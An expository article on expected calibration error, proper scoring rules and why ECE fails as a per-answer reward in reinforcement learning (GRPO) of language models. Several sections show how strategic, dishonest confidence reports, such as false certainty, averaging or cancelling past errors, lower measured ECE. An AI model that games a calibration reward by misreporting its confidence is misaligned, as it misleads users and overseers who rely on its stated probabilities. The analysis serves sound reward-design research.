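# Calibration error as a population statistic rather than a reward for single reports

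## Calibration, calibration error and the rewards used in training

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of how far a set of forecasts is from calibrated. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, compares the average probability in each group with the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now use it to evaluate classifiers and language models.

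A language model's forecasts are usually about its own answers. For example, a model might name a city as the capital of Kazakhstan and give that answer an 80 percent chance of being correct. A developer who wants these probabilities to be reliable might train the model by rewarding calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, but it is one number for a whole set of answers, while the usual training methods need a reward for each answer. Ideally, that reward is highest when the model reports the probability its information supports.

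The report, *r*, is the stated probability. The outcome, *y*, is 1 if the answer was right (or the event occurred) and 0 if not.

### Calibration belongs to a set of predictions

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers with report *c*, a fraction *c* are right:

$$P(y = 1 \mid r = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ the model uses.}$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration this way for classifiers, taking the probability over the joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of report and outcome occurs. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a weather forecaster by two functions. The first gives how often the forecaster announces each probability *x*, and the second gives how often it rains on the days when the forecaster announces *x*. The forecaster is calibrated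 if the second function equals *x* at every probability the forecaster announces.

A single prediction cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, since a fifth of such days should be dry. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the UK Met Office telling the public to look at "a long run of days". Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. A model that reports 0.7 on every question is calibrated on a quiz where it gets 70 percent right and overconfident on a harder one.

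Meteorologists were checking forecasts like this a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent. Brier (1950) noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts. Statisticians took up the subject later. Dawid (1982) defined a well-calibrated forecaster by long-run proportions in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, and DeGroot and Fienberg worked out how to compare calibrated forecasters.

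Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can bring stated and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on any sequence of events. The forecaster needs no knowledge of the events, which suggests that calibration is weak evidence of expertise.

Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure for neural networks. They found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than it was accurate, while the confidence of an older 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy. Papers differ on whom to credit for the measure. Guo and colleagues cite Naeini and colleagues (2015). *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) cites Foster and Vohra, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites DeGroot and Fienberg.

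### The formula, and twenty answers

The definition compares answers that share exactly the same report, and in a finite set there may be only one answer at 0.85. The usual remedy is to cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins. With *N* answers in total and $n_b$ of them in bin *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the fraction of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average report. Both are sums divided by $n_b$, so the bin size cancels:

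$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_{i \in b} (r_i - y_i)\Bigr|.$$

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write ECE in this second form, which is more convenient for thinking about rewards. The quantity between the absolute value bars is the bin imbalance, which is the sum of the reports in a bin minus the number of right answers there. A positive imbalance means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. ECE is the sum of the absolute imbalances, divided by *N*.

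For example, a model answers twenty questions, ten of them correctly. We sort its confidence reports into four bins of equal width, and a report on a boundary goes into the lower bin.

| Bin | Reports on right answers | Reports on wrong answers | Sum of reports | Number right | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | none | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40 | 1.60 | 2 | −0.40 |
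| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.75 | 2.80 | 2 | +0.80 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.95 | 7.20 | 6 | +1.20 |

The absolute imbalances add up to 2.80, and dividing by the 20 answers gives an ECE of 0.14. The first formula also gives 0.14, since the gaps between average report and accuracy are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 in bins of 4, 4, 4 and 8 answers.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, even when the answers and reports stay the same. With two bins instead of four, the +0.40 and −0.40 in the lower half cancel and ECE drops to 0.10. With a separate bin for every distinct report, it rises to 0.27.

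### The error of the model and the error of the sample

Behind these figures stands a quantity that does not depend on bins, the average gap over everything the model might be asked:

$$\text{population ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(y = 1 \mid r) - r\bigr|.$$

Plaud and colleagues call the population calibration error the True Calibration Error. Nobody can compute it from a finite sample when reports vary continuously, so the binned formula estimates it. For that reason, Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated".

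The estimate can be too low or too high. Wide bins can make it too low because overconfidence at one report cancels underconfidence at another, as happened above with two bins, and more data doesn't fix this. Small samples tend to make it too high because the absolute value turns chance deviations of either sign into positive error. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.7 on four answers, the fraction right can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Some gap is therefore certain, and its expected size is about 0.19, which is more than the error in the table. With 400 answers at 0.7, the expected gap falls to about 0.02.

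Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, analysed this upward bias and found that it changes fastest with sample size when the true error is low. Comparing ECE figures from test sets of different sizes therefore requires more care when the model is better calibrated. Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each bin. Plaud and colleagues cite a bound by Futami and Fujisawa under which the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers.

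### Scoring one report at a time

A scoring rule gives a number to one report and its outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* gets the best expected score by reporting *p*, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The standard example is the Brier score, $(r - y)^2$, where lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the outcome is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the expected score is

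$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,(r - y)^2 &= p(1 - r)^2 + (1 - p)r^2 \\
&= r^2 - 2pr + p \\
&= (r - p)^2 + p(1 - p).
\end{aligned}$$

The forecaster's report does not affect the second term in the last line. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.7 makes their expected score worse by 0.01, and reporting 0.9 makes it worse by 0.09.

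Some reasonable-looking penalties don't give the honest report the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report *r* and the outcome (0 or 1), rather than its square, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which is smallest at a report of 1. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit.

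Averaged over a set of predictions, the Brier score contains a calibration error. Suppose every report in bin *b* has the same value $r_b$, and write $f_b$ for the fraction right in the bin and $\bar f$ for the fraction right overall. Within a bin, $f_b$ plays the part that *p* played above, so the average score there is $(r_b - f_b)^2 + f_b(1 - f_b)$. Averaging over the bins, and separating the variation of outcomes within bins from the variation between them, gives

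$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(r_b - f_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(f_b - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1 - \bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration term uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them instead of taking their absolute values. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates spread around the overall rate, and so how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. It is subtracted because more spread lowers the score. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and changing the reports on a fixed set of answers does not affect it.

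If each report in the example is replaced by its bin's average report (0.10, 0.40, 0.70 or 0.90), ECE stays at 0.14. The Brier score is then 0.196, which is the calibration term (0.021) minus resolution (0.075) plus uncertainty (0.25). The original reports score 0.194 because their variation within the bins, which averaging removes, slightly improved the score. Most of the score comes from terms other than calibration, and a model that reported the average success rate of 0.5 for all twenty answers would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.25.

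Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, combine resolution and uncertainty into one term, refinement, and trace the two-part version to Sanders, Murphy, and DeGroot and Fienberg. They also found that the choice of the Brier score matters very little for calibration, because forecasts whose calibration term shrinks to zero under the Brier score do so under every bounded proper scoring rule. Refinement depends more on the choice of rule, and a comparison between two forecasters can come out differently under another proper rule.

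### From a score to a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model works through a question and gives an answer, and this complete response is called a rollout. A program checks the answer against a reference and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes rollouts with high rewards more likely and rollouts with low rewards less likely. Rewards are judged high or low against a baseline, because a right answer to a hard question teaches the model more than a right answer to an easy one. The advantage of a rollout is its reward relative to this baseline.

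Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. The method first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, DeepSeek-R1 later applied the approach at larger scale. The model produces a group of *G* rollouts for one question, each with a reward $R_i$, and the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

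A rollout whose reward is above the group's average gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.

When the reward depends only on correctness, the stated confidence does not affect the advantage. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO. Its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

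The most direct repair is to subtract a Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues did so in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes it, the model reasons and then gives both an answer and a confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the combined reward as

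$$R = y - (r - y)^2.$$

Here is what the two rewards do to four invented rollouts for one question.

| Answer | Report | Correctness reward | Advantage | Reward with Brier penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.9 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.99 | +1.07 |
| right | 0.6 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.84 | +0.84 |
| wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| wrong | 0.8 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.64 | −1.36 |

Under the correctness reward the two wrong answers are equally bad. The Brier penalty makes the confident mistake much worse than the hesitant one.

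Some features of GRPO matter for any reward of this sort. In the standard version, every token of a rollout shares the same advantage, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, so a penalty for a bad report falls equally on the reasoning before it. The model also learns only from reports that appear in the rollouts. If it always reports 0.9, a report of 0.5 is never rewarded, however well it would have scored. And when every rollout in a group has the same reward, the numerator of each advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

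## What one report adds to the calibration error of a set

One way to turn ECE into a reward for every rollout is to measure how much each report adds to the error. There are several ways to measure this, and in all of them a report's contribution depends on the other answers in the set. The honest report often doesn't get the highest reward.

### No score for single reports averages to ECE

No function *g*(*r*, *y*) of one report and its outcome has an average over every set equal to the ECE of that set. Suppose one did. A right answer with a report of 0.5, in a set by itself, has an ECE of 0.5, so *g*(0.5, 1) = 0.5. A wrong answer with the same report, in a set by itself, also has an ECE of 0.5, so *g*(0.5, 0) = 0.5. The average of *g* over a set containing both answers is then 0.5, but the ECE of that set is 0 because half of the answers at 0.5 are right. The choice of bins makes no difference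 because equal reports always share a bin.

Using a different function for each size of set doesn't help. Two right answers at 0.5 have an ECE of 0.5, and so do two wrong ones. The function for sets of two would therefore have to equal 0.5 for both outcomes, so it would again give 0.5 for one right and one wrong answer, where the ECE is 0.

Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*, call calibration "inherently a performance metric on sets of data", so they train classifiers on small sets of examples instead of single ones. ECE is sometimes wrongly described as an average of errors on single examples. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), for instance, describes taking the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence for each example and averaging the differences. On the twenty answers in the earlier table, that would give 0.335 instead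 of 0.14. This calculation is also the same as the absolute penalty discussed earlier, which is not proper.

Nor can a score for single answers be guaranteed to match the population ECE on average over many random samples. Suppose a model always reports 0.5 and is right with probability *θ*. Its population ECE is |*θ* − 0.5|, which is V-shaped, but the expected score of one answer is *θg*(0.5, 1) + (1 − *θ*)*g*(0.5, 0), which is linear in *θ*. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical argument to extend this result to estimates that combine *n* answers in any way. The expected value of such an estimate is a polynomial in *θ*, and a polynomial has no corner, so no estimate is right on average for every *θ*, whatever the sample size.

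They also proved that no fixed proper scoring rule makes a misreport *r* raise the expected penalty by |*r* − *p*|, where *p* is the true probability. Under the Brier score the increase is (*r* − *p*)². ECE uses absolute gaps, so no proper scoring rule corresponds to it in this way.

Once the whole set is known, there is a simple way to divide ECE among the reports. Let $s_b$ be +1 if bin *b* has a positive imbalance and −1 if it has a negative one. Then

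$$N \cdot \text{ECE} = \sum_i s_{b(i)}\,(r_i - y_i),$$

where *b*(*i*) is the bin of report *i*. The share of each report is its own error, *r* − *y*, times a sign that depends on everything in the bin. The estimator of Berta and colleagues has the same form, and a second model, fitted on other answers, supplies the signs.

These shares can look odd. In the earlier table, the bin from 0.25 to 0.50 is underconfident, so the wrong answer at 0.40 lowers the error, with a share of −0.40, and the right answer at 0.40 raises it, with a share of +0.60.

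### The change when a report joins the set

The contribution of a report can also mean the difference it makes when it joins a set. Let *B* be the imbalance of the bin before the report arrives. The total absolute imbalance, which is *N* times ECE, then changes by

$$\Delta = |B + r - y| - |B|.$$

If the number of answers is fixed in advance, a lower total always means a lower ECE.

Since *r* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, one report cannot reverse the sign of an imbalance that is at least 1 in size. The absolute values then drop out. If the answer is right with probability *p*,

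$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta = \begin{cases} r - p & \text{if } B \ge 1, \\ p - r & \text{if } B \le -1. \end{cases}$$

The best report is at the lower end of an overconfident bin and at the upper end of an underconfident one. The forecaster's probability *p* shifts the expected change in calibration error by the same amount for every report in the bin, so it doesn't affect which report is best.

When the imbalance is smaller than 1, the best report depends a little on the belief. In an empty bin, Δ is the absolute penalty |*r* − *y*|. If a single bin covers the whole range and has an imbalance of +0.4, the best report is 0.6 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

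Suppose a model has given ten answers, each with a report of 0.9, and all ten were right. The reports add up to 9, so the imbalance of the top bin is −1. The model now gives an eleventh answer, which has a 30 percent chance of being right. The bin that contains 0.3 is empty so far.

| Report on the new answer | Change if right | Change if wrong | Expected change | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
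| 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.42 | 0.21 |

The two criteria rank the reports in opposite orders. The ten answers had an ECE of 0.10. A false report of 1.0 on the eleventh lowers the expected ECE to 0.027 because the answer is probably wrong, while the honest report raises it to 0.129. If the answer were certain to be wrong, a report of 1.0 would bring ECE to zero.

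A forecaster can even lower the expected total without knowing anything about the next outcome. In *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, Qiao and Valiant (2020) consider a forecaster whose reports have been too high at one probability, say 0.4, and too low at a higher one, say 0.8, with an imbalance of at least 1 in size at each. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them. A report of 0.4 changes the total by 0.4 − *y*, and a report of 0.8 changes it by *y* − 0.8. The outcome cancels in the average, so the expected total falls by 0.2 whether or not it rains.

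Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, build a complete forecasting procedure on this idea, which explains how a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated. Each new forecast tends to err in the opposite direction from past ones, and they call this "backcasting". Their analysis uses squared imbalances, for which the change is

$$(B + r - y)^2 - B^2 = 2B(r - y) + (r - y)^2.$$

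The last term is the Brier score. The belief now matters throughout, but the term before the Brier score moves the best report from *p* to *p* − *B*, or as close to that as the bin allows. No other formula removes this problem entirely when forecasts are made one after another. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that any measure able to separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run sometimes favours a false report.

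### The same mistake in different sets

Since Δ depends on *B*, the same report with the same outcome can raise the total in one set and lower it in another. The next table shows the effect of adding one more answer at 0.9 to each of three bins that already hold ten answers at 0.9.

| Already in the bin | Imbalance | Change from a wrong answer | Change from a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten right | −1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
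| nine right | 0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| eight right | +1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

The Brier score would be 0.81 for the wrong answer and 0.01 for the right one in all three cases. If a model received −Δ as its reward, the same confident mistake would get 0.9 in the first set and −0.9 in the third.

A small change in the report can have a similar effect if it moves the report into another bin. In the set of twenty answers, the bin from 0.25 to 0.50 has an imbalance of −0.40 and the bin above it has +0.80. A new wrong answer changes the total by −0.30 if its report is 0.50, and by +0.51 if its report is 0.51. A new right answer changes the total by +0.50 if its report is 0.50, and by −0.49 if its report is 0.51.

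ECE can also jump in this way. In the earlier example of two answers at 0.5, one right and one wrong, moving the right answer to 0.501 and the wrong one to 0.499 makes both reports slightly better. But if a bin edge lies between the new values, ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists this discontinuity as one of ECE's main shortcomings. Foster and Hart remove the jumps by dividing each forecast among neighbouring bins in proportions that change gradually, but the effect of a report still depends on the existing imbalances in the bins it is added to.

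How much each answer adds also depends on the order of the answers, which is arbitrary. If the two answers at 0.5 arrive one at a time, the first adds 0.5 to the total and the second subtracts 0.5, so whichever comes second is credited with reducing the error, whether it is right or wrong. The changes add up to the correct total in any order.

### Leave-one-out credit

One can avoid the question of order by treating every report as the last to arrive. Compute the total with all the answers, remove answer *i*, and compute it again. If *B* now stands for the imbalance with answer *i* included, its leave-one-out credit is

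$$L_i = |B| - |B - (r_i - y_i)|.$$

A negative value means the answer lowered the error. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, describes two systems that use leave-one-out comparisons to judge the turns of individual agents. For calibration, the method takes little compute because it uses reports and outcomes already on record, without running the model again.

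The credits are well defined, but they generally don't add up to the total. The two answers at 0.5 each get −0.5, which adds up to −1, but the total is 0. For training, this matters less than the incentive. The total equals $L_i$ plus the total for all the other answers, which report *i* cannot affect. Any change to report *i* that lowers its expected credit therefore lowers the expected error of the set by the same amount. In the example with eleven answers, the expected credit is −0.70 for false certainty and +0.42 for honesty, as before. Leave-one-out credit is not proper because it gives each report the same incentives as ECE.

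The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the change in calibration error from adding a report over every possible order of adding the reports. The shares add up to the total, and each of the two answers at 0.5 gets 0. The Shapley value can be harder to compute than leave-one-out credit. *CASI* (2026) applies it to language models that issue several search requests for one shared reward. The paper notes that with four or more items, the calculation generally requires the values of other subsets besides the full set, the single items and the sets with one item missing. The exception is when the values of the items add up, which they don't for ECE.

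Shapley values do not favor the honest report here either. Suppose the eleventh answer has a report of 1.0. If it is wrong and arrives after *k* of the ten right answers, it changes the total by 1 − 0.2*k*, which averages to 0 over all positions. If it is right, the change is always 0. The report of 1.0 therefore has an expected share of 0, while the honest report of 0.3 is still alone in its bin and has an expected share of +0.42.

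### Batches and large sets

In these examples the forecaster knows the imbalance. A model that answers a batch of questions at once receives no outcomes until it has given every report, so, as Qiao and Valiant point out, it cannot cover up past errors as a daily forecaster can. But it may still have evidence that it tends to be underconfident in some range, and even without such evidence there is an incentive to place reports in bins that hold many answers.

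For example, suppose that the top bin holds 100 answers at 0.9, each with a true 90 percent chance of being right. The bin's imbalance is unknown and zero on average. Adding an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right raises the expected total by only about 0.07 if it is reported at 0.9, because its error often cancels some of the chance deviation already in the bin. An honest report of 0.3, alone in its bin, raises the expected total by 0.42. If that bin already held 100 calibrated answers at 0.3, the honest report would add only about 0.04. Whether the honest report adds less expected error than the dishonest one therefore depends on how the other reports are spread across the bins.

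Changing one report among *N* moves ECE by at most 2/*N*, which is 0.0002 for ten thousand answers, so the incentive for a single report is negligible in a large set. It can still matter in training, because training changes the model's policy, its general way of turning questions into answers and reports, and one update can shift the reports on many similar questions at once.

Multiplying the earlier example by a hundred gives a thousand right answers reported at 0.9 and a hundred answers that each have a 30 percent chance of being right. If the model honestly reports 0.3 on those hundred, the expected ECE is about 0.094. If it reports 1.0 on them instead, the expected ECE falls to about 0.027. A set ten thousand times larger would give nearly the same two figures. Raising the thousand reports of 0.9 to 1.0 and leaving the others honest would lower ECE further, to about 0.003. But a model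 that has not yet learned to do this gets a large reward for the false reports.

With unlimited data, no policy could have lower calibration error than reporting the true probability on every question, though reporting the overall success rate on every question would do equally well. In finite samples, strategic forecasting can achieve lower error than honest forecasting. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that the gap in total error can grow in proportion to the number of predictions, so dividing by *N* does not eliminate it.

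## When a dishonest report lowers the measured error

A calibration measure is truthful if its expected value is lowest when every report is the true probability. ECE is not truthful.

### Ties with unlimited data

With unlimited data, honest reports have no lower calibration error than base-rate reporting, which assigns the average success rate to every prediction. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half. Reporting 0.6 on every question gives a population ECE of zero, and so does honestly reporting 0.9 and 0.3.

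Many calibrated policies lie between these two. A model can sort questions into groups by any property and report the group's success rate as its confidence in each answer. A model that grouped questions by the weekday on which users asked them would be as well calibrated as one that reported the true probability for each question. A reward based on population ECE would therefore not reward a model for learning which questions are hard.

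Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, give an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster announces 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry day, while another announces 50 percent every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a Brier score of 0.25.

### Why averaging beats honesty on a finite sample

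Hartline and colleagues consider *N* predictions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If ECE groups only identical reports, each honest report is almost certainly alone in its bin. The observed frequency in each bin is then 0 or 1, so the gap between frequency and report is always at least 1/3. The average gap is about 0.48, and more data doesn't reduce it. Reporting 0.5 every time puts all the outcomes in one bin, where the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, to about 0.04 for a hundred predictions and 0.004 for ten thousand.

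Even reporting 0.9 every time, which is badly miscalibrated, gives an ECE of about 0.40 here, lower than the 0.48 for honest reports. The Brier score ranks the policies correctly, with 0.241 for honest reports, 0.25 for a constant 0.5 and 0.41 for a constant 0.9.

Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, point out that with *m* bins and *N* predictions, the honest error is of order √(*m*/*N*), while the constant report's error is still of order 1/√*N*. With ten bins and 1,000 predictions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, honest reports have an expected ECE of about 0.032, and a constant report of 0.5 has about 0.010. With 100,000 predictions, both figures are ten times smaller, but the honest error is still about three times as large as the constant report's.

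Hartline and colleagues also proved a more general result. Take any set of reports and any outcomes, and replace every report with the average of the reports. ECE never rises. For binned ECE the proof takes one line. If $B_b$ is the imbalance of bin *b*, then

$$N \cdot \text{ECE} = \sum_b |B_b| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_b B_b\Bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_i r_i - \sum_i y_i\Bigr|,$$

and the right-hand side is the total error when every report equals the average, since all the reports then share a bin. Averaging lets overconfidence in one bin cancel underconfidence in another.

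The twenty answers from the first section have an average report of 0.6, and ten of them are right. Reporting 0.6 on all twenty would lower ECE from 0.14 to 0.10, but it would worsen the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.26. The model can do this without any information about the outcomes.

The theorem also covers two measures that researchers designed to avoid the sudden jumps of ECE:

- Smooth calibration error replaces the bins with weights that change gradually with the report, and takes the weights that reveal the largest error. One permitted choice gives every report the same weight, so the error is at least the difference between the average report and the share of events that happened. That difference is the entire error of the averaged reports.
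- Distance to calibration measures how far the reports would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. The theorem applies to a version called the lower distance. Calibrated reports must have the same average as the outcomes, so the average move is again at least this difference.

The result also holds for versions of ECE, binned ECE and the lower distance that square the gaps or raise them to any higher power.

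Averaging the reports often makes the error strictly smaller. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two predictions whose true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The most likely result, with probability 9/16, is that only the second event happens. Reporting 0.5 twice is then perfectly calibrated, while the honest reports are each off by 0.25. Over all four results, the honest reports have an expected ECE of 0.375, and the constant reports have half that. The expected smooth calibration error is 0.234 for the honest reports and 0.188 for the constant ones.

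How much averaging helps depends on the measure. Hartline and colleagues note that smooth calibration error is approximately truthful when the forecaster gives all the reports before seeing any outcomes, meaning that dishonest reports can lower the error only by a limited factor. ECE on distinct reports has no such limit, because the error of honest reports stays constant while the error from reporting the average goes to zero.

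### Cancelling past errors

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next report can do better than averaging. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with a sequence of three-event blocks. In each block, the first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows this pattern.

| Event | Outcome | Honest report | Strategic report after a toss of 1 | Strategic report after a toss of 0 |
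|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 or 0 with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second | always 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| third | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The honest forecaster makes no error on the second and third events, but the coin tosses rarely split exactly in half. With 100 blocks, the number of ones typically differs from 50 by about 4, and with 10,000 blocks it differs from 5,000 by about 40. So the total error, which is *N* times ECE, grows with the square root of *N*.

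The strategic forecaster uses the certain events to offset the result of the coin toss. If the toss gave 1, they report 0.5 for an event they know will not happen, and if it gave 0, they report 0.5 for one they know will happen. Every block then contains two reports of 0.5, one followed by a 1 and one by a 0, so the calibration error is zero. The strategy doubles each block's total Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.5.

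The honest forecaster's error becomes much larger if each coin has a slightly different bias. In this version, by Haghtalab and colleagues, the honest reports for the tosses are all distinct and lie between 1/4 and 3/4. Each toss then adds at least 1/4 to the total error, which is at least *N*/12. The strategic forecaster still reports 0.5 for every toss, cancels the resulting error as before, and ends with none.

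They call the difference between the two forecasters a truthfulness gap and looked for such gaps in the main calibration measures. The table gives the total errors in the examples they constructed.

| Measure | Error of a strategic forecaster | Error of an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | order *N* |
| Maximum swap regret | 0 | order *N* |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | order √*N* |
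| Distance from calibration | 0 | order √*N* |
| Interval calibration error | 0 | order √*N* |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | order √*N* |
| U-calibration error | at most a constant | order √*N* |

Interval calibration error uses the most favourable bins but adds a penalty for wide ones, and the Laplace-kernel error is a variant of smooth calibration error. The two regret measures concern people who act on the forecasts. U-calibration error is the most that any decision-maker could lose by trusting the reports instead of the best single probability chosen in hindsight. Maximum swap regret is stricter because it allows a different replacement, also chosen in hindsight, for each reported value.

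The gap for U-calibration is surprising because its definition uses only proper scoring rules, and honesty gives the best expected score under each of them. But U-calibration takes the worst result over all the rules, and which rule is worst depends on the outcomes. Suppose 500 coin tosses are followed by 500 events that are certain to happen. A strategic forecaster reports 5/8 for every toss. About 250 tosses give 1, which leaves an imbalance of about +62.5. The forecaster keeps reporting 5/8 for about 167 of the certain events, each of which lowers the imbalance by 3/8, until it is about zero, and reports 1 for the rest.

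Proper scoring rules have no truthfulness gap, but Haghtalab and colleagues do not count them as calibration measures. They require a calibration measure to be complete, which means in part that the average error goes to zero when a forecaster gives the correct constant probability for a long series of identical events. The Brier score does not meet this requirement, because a forecaster who reports 0.5 on every toss of a fair coin always scores 0.25.

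Truthfulness gaps are also common outside specially built examples. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that for any *N* independent events whose probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, honest forecasting has a smooth calibration error of order √*N*, while some other strategy keeps the error to a power of log *N*. This strategy reports roughly the average probability for the first half of the events, then shifts its reports slightly to bring the accumulated imbalance back towards zero, and repeats the process on any remaining events.

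If forecasts can influence events, the problem is not limited to calibration measures. In another of their examples, the first event is a coin toss. If the forecaster reports 0 for it, none of the later events happen. Otherwise, the later events are coin tosses too. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 throughout and has a total error of order √*N*, while one who always reports 0 has an expected total error of 0.5. The false reports also have a better Brier score, with an expected total of 0.5 compared with *N*/4 for the honest ones.

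### Jumps and exaggerated uncertainty

Both kinds of gain described so far come from cancelling errors. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found two other incentives for dishonesty in U-calibration. Scoring a random subset of the predictions, as Haghtalab and colleagues do, makes cancelling less useful but removes neither of these incentives.

Sudden jumps in the measure are one reason a dishonest report can lower the measured error. Suppose half the reports are 0.499 and all of those events happen, while the other half are 0.501 and none of those events happen. Someone who acts whenever the probability is above 0.5 will make the wrong decision every time, so the U-calibration error is proportional to *N*. Changing every report to 0.5 would reduce the error to zero.

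Honest reports are unlikely to produce this pattern when the true probabilities are fixed in advance, but they always do in a sequence that works like a binary search. The true probability starts at 0.5, then rises slightly after each event that happens and falls slightly after each one that does not, with every step half the size of the one before. For example, it might rise to 0.505 after the first event happens and fall to 0.5025 after the second does not. Because the steps halve, the probability never returns to a value it has left, so the events that happened are exactly those whose probability was below the final value. Honest reports therefore have an error of order *N*, while a constant report of 0.5 has an error of order √*N* if the steps are small enough.

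Qiao and Zhao proved that no measure can avoid such a gap if it both limits what decision-makers can lose by trusting the forecasts and gives reports of 0.5 on *N* fair coin tosses an expected total error that grows no faster than order √*N*. This limit is mainly theoretical, because the construction sets the true probabilities with extreme precision, and nobody would expect a set of exam questions to follow it. They also found that a little random noise in the probabilities largely removes the conflict.

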